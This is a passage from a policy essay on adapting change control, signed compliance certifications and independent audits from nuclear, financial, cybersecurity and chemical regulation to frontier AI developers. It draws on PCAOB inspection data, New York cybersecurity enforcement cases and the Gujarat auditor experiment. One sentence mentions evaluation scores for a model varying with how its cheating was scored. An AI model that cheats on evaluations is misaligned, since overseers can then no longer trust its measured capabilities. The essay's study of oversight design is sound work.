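There is a good case against borrowing from these industries at all. The nuclear criteria refer repeatedly to accidents listed in the safety report, which reflects well-understood physics and long operating experience. Someone reviewing a change to a frontier model has no comparable list, and would often have to admit not knowing whether a new type of accident is possible. Either almost every retraining run would need approval, or reviewers would learn to answer "no" without much basis, and the paperwork would make the result look more reliable than it was.

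The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warns that existing nuclear requirements grew out of experience with large water-cooled reactors and may not be enough for new designs with different coolants and little operating history. If rules don't transfer reliably between types of reactor, they are even less likely to transfer to language models.

Change control doesn't require precise knowledge of the risk. American regulators first adopted a version of the 50.59 rule in 1962, when the country had few commercial reactors and little operating experience. When Federal Register (1999) published the revised rule, operators still couldn't use probabilistic risk calculations to apply it, and they have relied largely on engineering judgement since. Even a reviewer's uncertainty about whether a change creates a new hazard is useful, because the developer can limit the feature while it runs tests.

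The reply justifies using the same procedure for AI, but not expecting the same safety from it as in the other industries. A nuclear operator can use 50.59 only after the NRC has examined and licensed the plant, whose design includes large margins for error. A frontier developer compares each new version with a baseline it approved itself, and if that baseline is unsafe, change control can't correct it. The 737 MAX shows that a documented design, a narrow purpose and decades of accident data don't help much when people fail to update the assessment.

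Prior approval is the hardest part to transfer to AI for now. A 12-month approval schedule would outlast three generations of models at the release rate that Gomez, Buick and colleagues cite. Prior approval also requires many expert officials, and even the NRC is struggling to keep the ones it has. FedScoop reports unusually high attrition at the agency and a White House proposal to cut nearly 200 more full-time staff. One commissioner, Bradley Crowell, told Congress that the NRC had lost its most experienced people and would replace them with interns and fellows. A new AI regulator would recruit from a smaller pool and compete for staff with the companies it regulated. It would therefore probably have to reserve approval for a few irreversible changes, such as publishing a model's weights.

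## Do recurring certifications and paid audits produce truthful reports?

Without prior approval, officials depend largely on what AI companies and their auditors report, and these reports can be almost worthless. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examined factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but 59% actually did.

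A yearly compliance certification is informative only if companies that have broken the rules are less likely to sign it than companies that haven't. Suppose 80% of companies comply, and all of them sign. If 90% of the others sign too, 82% of the companies that sign are compliant, only slightly more than the 80% of all companies. If 20% of the others sign, the figure is 95%. Finance and cybersecurity regulators have tried several ways to discourage false signatures.

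### Signed accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify in every annual and quarterly report that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, such as having a second person approve large payments.

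An officer who signs "to my knowledge" has a reason to know as little as possible. The Act makes it harder to stay uninformed by requiring officers to certify that they designed the controls so that material information reaches them, and that they evaluated those controls within the 90 days before the report. They must also tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls.

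The personal penalties are severe on paper. FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* lists maximum penalties of a $1 million fine and 10 years in prison for knowingly certifying a report that doesn't meet the requirements, and $5 million and 20 years for doing so wilfully. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the two officers must also repay bonuses and profits on company shares from the 12 months after the faulty report. The text doesn't require the misconduct to be their own.

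Management assesses once a year whether the controls are effective, and at larger companies the outside auditor gives its own opinion. Management can't just say that it has noticed no problem. According to FindLaw, it also can't call the controls effective if it has found a material weakness, which is broadly a flaw that could let a material error through.

The rule on changes is the part that most resembles a duty to report a material capability change. eCFR's *Controls and procedures* requires management to evaluate, every quarter, any change that has materially affected the company's internal control or is reasonably likely to. The company then discloses the change. The rule sets no numerical threshold, and because it covers changes that are "reasonably likely" to have a material effect, management can't wait until the effect occurs.

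*Analysis of Quarterly Internal Controls Disclosures* (2005) points out that improvements count as well. This is useful because a company that reports a change isn't necessarily admitting a fault. However, the article's quick look through filings from that time found only six disclosures that came close to being positive. The evidence is old and thin, but it suggests that some companies thought the rule was about bad news. An AI version should probably say explicitly that Larkfield has to report a better filter as well as a worse one.

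### Who checks the financial auditors?

Listed companies choose and pay their auditors, much as the factories in Gujarat did. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act therefore created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors' work. The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and other auditors of listed companies at least every three years, and publishes a report on each inspection.

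The most serious finding about an individual audit is a "Part I.A" deficiency, which inspectors record when they believe the firm signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence. The table gives the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency, from Ho and Flook (2026), *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
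| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Across all inspected firms, the PCAOB put the rate at 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Audits of brokerage firms did worse, with inspectors finding faults in 66% of those they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

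A deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were wrong, as the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* stresses on behalf of the profession. The company may have reported correct figures that its auditor hadn't checked properly. Inspectors also select most audits because they look risky, so the deficiency rates don't describe audits in general. Even so, these firms have worked for decades under licences, detailed standards and regular inspections. AI auditors have none of these yet, so it would be surprising if their first reports were better supported.

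The sudden improvement in 2025 is hard to interpret. Inspectors examined about 255 audits by the four largest firms in each of the last two years, so the difference between the two years' rates has a standard error of about 3 points. The 12-point fall is four times as large, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. EY attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) suggests that the PCAOB may have become more lenient. Continuing the earlier trend would have given a rate of 14% to 17%. The final reports on Deloitte and KPMG are dated 21 May 2026, while EY's is dated 22 July, and the article suggests that some firms may have persuaded the PCAOB to drop findings. Firms can challenge a draft report through a confidential process. The article describes its explanation as speculative,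 but less so than a sudden improvement at all four firms.

The audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), is weaker than it was. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, has since replaced all but one of its members. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. Accounting Today's *SEC OKs slimmer budget and salaries for PCAOB* reports a 9.4% budget cut for 2026, to $362.1 million. The board has approved $350 million for 2027, but the SEC still had to clear that budget as of 23 November, according to *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026).

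Deficiency rates depend on both how good the audits are and how strict the inspectors are. A regulator of AI auditors could separate the two by having inspectors regrade some old audit files every year without seeing the earlier grades. If they found fewer faults in the same files than in earlier years, the inspections would have changed.

An SEC proposal from May 2026 would also exempt about 81% of reporting companies from the requirement to get an auditor's opinion on their internal controls. These companies account for only about 6.5% of the value of publicly traded shares, according to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, objects that the exemption would become the permanent default instead of a temporary concession to new companies. The proposal was not yet final on 5 November, according to Seyfarth's *Less Is More?* (2026).

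Personal liability also depends on someone bringing cases. The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions in fiscal year 2026, the fewest since 1991, according to The Straits Times' *US SEC enforcement activity plunges two years into Trump administration* (2026). The SEC's leaders say the number of cases is a poor measure of effectiveness. They have continued to pursue individuals, who were involved in two-thirds of the standalone cases. The Legal 500's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results For Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) describes one of these cases, against a former finance chief who had the company file its annual report before the auditors gave final approval.

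### A form for admitting failure

New York's cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500, applies to banks, insurers and other firms that the state's Department of Financial Services supervises. By 15 April each year, Section 500.17 requires each firm to certify that it materially complied with the regulation during the previous calendar year or acknowledge that it didn't. A firm that acknowledges noncompliance must identify the sections it failed to comply with, describe the nature and extent of the failure, and either give a timetable for repairs or confirm that it has finished them. The highest-ranking executive and the head of information security sign either form.

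A certification to NYDFS must rest on enough data and documents to determine and demonstrate compliance. Paul Hastings' *You've Got Mail* explains that firms don't send these records to the department but must keep them for five years. On the older form, NYDFS's *Certification of Compliance*, the board or a senior officer certified compliance to the best of their knowledge. Firms that knew they had fallen short had no equivalent option until the department added one in 2023.

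Healthplex, a licensed insurance agent, shows what can go wrong when nobody tests a signed certification. An attacker tricked an employee with a fake email and got into an account containing private health data. Pillsbury's *NYDFS Penalty Cybersecurity Regs* reports that the breach affected tens of thousands of consumers. The company had no adequate policy for deleting old data, and the account didn't require a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. Healthplex also took more than four months to notify the New York Department of Financial Services, which requires notice within 72 hours.

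Healthplex had nevertheless certified compliance on time every year. The National Law Review says the department found the certifications for 2018 to 2021 improper, while Steptoe's *Three Key Takeaways from the NY DFS Healthplex Settlement* gives the years as 2017 to 2021. In August 2025 Healthplex agreed to pay a $2 million penalty, which also covered the other violations, and to hire an outside auditor.

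The regulator had apparently accepted at least four false certifications before the attack exposed the problem. A similar delay would be much worse with a frontier model, because the event that exposes a false statement could be the catastrophe the law is meant to prevent.

A signatory can also certify something false in good faith. The insurer First Unum certified compliance while a configuration error let more connections than the company intended skip the second identity check. Linklaters' *NYDFS to Covered Entities* reports that, after two incidents, First Unum and the related company Paul Revere had to pay $1.8 million. A test might have revealed the faulty setting, but threatening the signatory with a larger penalty wouldn't have.

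New York's new office for frontier AI is part of the same department, so its officials already have a model if they decide to add a signed statement. A form like New York's would have given Larkfield an obvious way to report its unlogged routing rule, but someone preparing its annual statement would still have had to look for the rule.

### Three years for chemicals, ten for reactors

Some industries go much longer between reviews. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety standard covers plants that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals. At least every three years, the employer must evaluate whether the plant follows the standard, certify that it has done this evaluation, and document its response to each finding. At least one person who knows the process must help conduct the audit, but that person can be an employee.

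European nuclear plants have broader and less frequent reviews. A 2014 EU directive requires operators to reassess a plant's safety at least every ten years. The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends that these reviews cover ageing equipment, operating experience, the combined effect of past modifications, and differences between the plant and current standards. The United States relies on continuous inspection, change control and licence renewal instead of requiring a ten-yearly review.

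| | US chemical plants | EU nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|
| Longest interval | three years | ten years |
| Main question | does the plant follow the rules? | is the design still safe enough by current standards? |
| Between reviews | the employer assesses changes before making them | the operator screens changes, and the regulator inspects the plant |

These intervals can work because neither industry waits for the periodic review before examining a change. A chemical plant must have a written procedure for assessing any change to its chemicals, equipment or methods, except a like-for-like replacement. It must also train affected staff before start-up. That leaves slow-moving problems and missed changes for the periodic review.

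The longest acceptable interval between reviews depends on how many changes go unassessed. A plant that makes 50 changes a year and fails to assess 1% of them would have five unassessed changes after ten years. Larkfield makes 1,000 changes a year, so at the same error rate it would have five after six months. A ten-year interval would therefore be far too long for a frontier developer, even one with very good change control.

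Change control depends on honest records, but the chemical rule lets a company's own staff do the audit. Using an outside auditor doesn't guarantee honest records either, as the old system in Gujarat showed.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The state already required heavily polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose its auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it. An auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the client.

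Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment involving 473 plants. They randomly divided the plants into two groups. One kept the old arrangement, while the other got a package of reforms:

- The plant no longer chose its auditor, because the researchers assigned one at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements.
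- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, many reported readings were just below the legal limit, although the true readings were typically higher. The auditors' reports on particles were nearly uninformative. Even if every violation they reported was real, only 44% of the plants they passed met the limit, compared with 41% of all plants.

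Under the reforms, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution standard. Auditors who worked under the old and new systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

In response, the plants cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The reductions were largest among the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator. This suggests that accurate reports helped partly because the regulator was prepared to act on them.

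The experiment is much stronger evidence than a comparison between countries or years, because randomly assigning plants made the two groups similar at the start. But every plant in the reform group got the whole package, so the results don't show how much of the effect came from central payment, random assignment of auditors or repeat measurements. Regulators who adopt only the cheapest part can't assume they will get the same result.

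### Applying this to AI audits

The problem of companies paying their own examiners exists in AI. In Illinois, developers will hire their own auditors. Even under the state's independence rules, an auditor may hope that a satisfied client will hire it again.

The reforms would be harder to copy because so few firms can audit AI systems. Suppose six firms are qualified to audit Larkfield, and two have other business with it. A random draw among the remaining four would still prevent Larkfield from choosing the most lenient one. But Larkfield could try to stay on good terms with all four, and a firm that expects to be drawn again in a few years might want to avoid a dispute. A larger pool would help, but only if the added firms could do the work.

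Central payment is easier to arrange. Listed companies and brokers already pay a fee that supports the PCAOB, although it funds inspections of the auditors, not the audits themselves. AI developers could pay into a similar fund according to their size, and the fund could pay each auditor a fixed fee high enough to cover proper testing. Whoever runs the fund and draws up the list of auditors would have a lot of influence. The PCAOB's recent history shows that politicians can put pressure on such a body, so the lottery and the list should at least be public.

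Repeat measurements are the hardest part of the Gujarat audits to transfer to AI. In Gujarat, a second team could return to the same chimney and compare its reading with a numerical limit. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed more than twentyfold depending on how METR scored cheating. Two honest teams could disagree by that much, and a regulator might mistake the disagreement for fraud.

Repeat checks should therefore start with facts that both teams can establish in the same way. A second team could repeat the filter test on a fixed set of questions, count the releases in the deployment history, or confirm which model answers customers at night. If the second team repeats one in five measurements at random, it has a 20% chance of checking a single falsified result. If the auditor falsified ten results, the chance of checking at least one rises to 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

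Paying auditors more when their results agree would be risky for capability tests. An auditor who found a better scaffold might get a much higher score from the model than the second team did, and lose money for doing better work. The regulator should first find out why the results differ, and pay a bonus for accuracy only where the correct answer is clear.

Regulators could also look for results clustered just under the limit, the pattern that exposed the Gujarat auditors. If Larkfield is allowed to miss at most 5% of dangerous requests, and a dozen reports in a row give a rate between 4.7% and 4.9%, somebody should repeat the tests. The explanation may be innocent, since engineers often stop improving a filter once it passes.

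No one has tested these arrangements on audits of frontier AI, so some extrapolation is unavoidable. In the table, "analogy only" marks choices that have a working example in another field but whose effect on truthfulness is not measured in the evidence here.

| Choice | Possible version for AI | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | a common fund pays a fixed fee | the Gujarat experiment, as part of the package |
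| Who chooses the auditor? | a random draw among qualified firms without conflicts | the same |
| Does anyone repeat the checks? | a second team repeats a random sample of agreed measurements | the same |
| Is the signatory personally liable? | penalties for knowingly false statements, and a duty to explain how the officer checked | analogy only, from finance |
| Can the company admit failure? | a second form for the breach, its extent and the repair date | analogy only, from New York's cybersecurity rule |
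| Can full reviews be infrequent? | only for slow-moving matters, with separate reviews of changes | analogy only, from chemical and nuclear plants |

A form for admitting failure may go unused if nobody checks the companies that certify success. Suppose Larkfield would face a $1 million penalty if it were caught hiding a breach, and the chance of discovery is 10%. The expected penalty is $100,000, so admitting the breach is cheaper only if it costs less than that. If random checks raise the chance of discovery to 50%, admission is cheaper up to $500,000. This comparison leaves out conscience, reputation and any personal penalty for the signatory. A regulator also has to penalise an admitted breach less than a hidden one, but enough that companies don't prefer confessing every year to repairing the fault.
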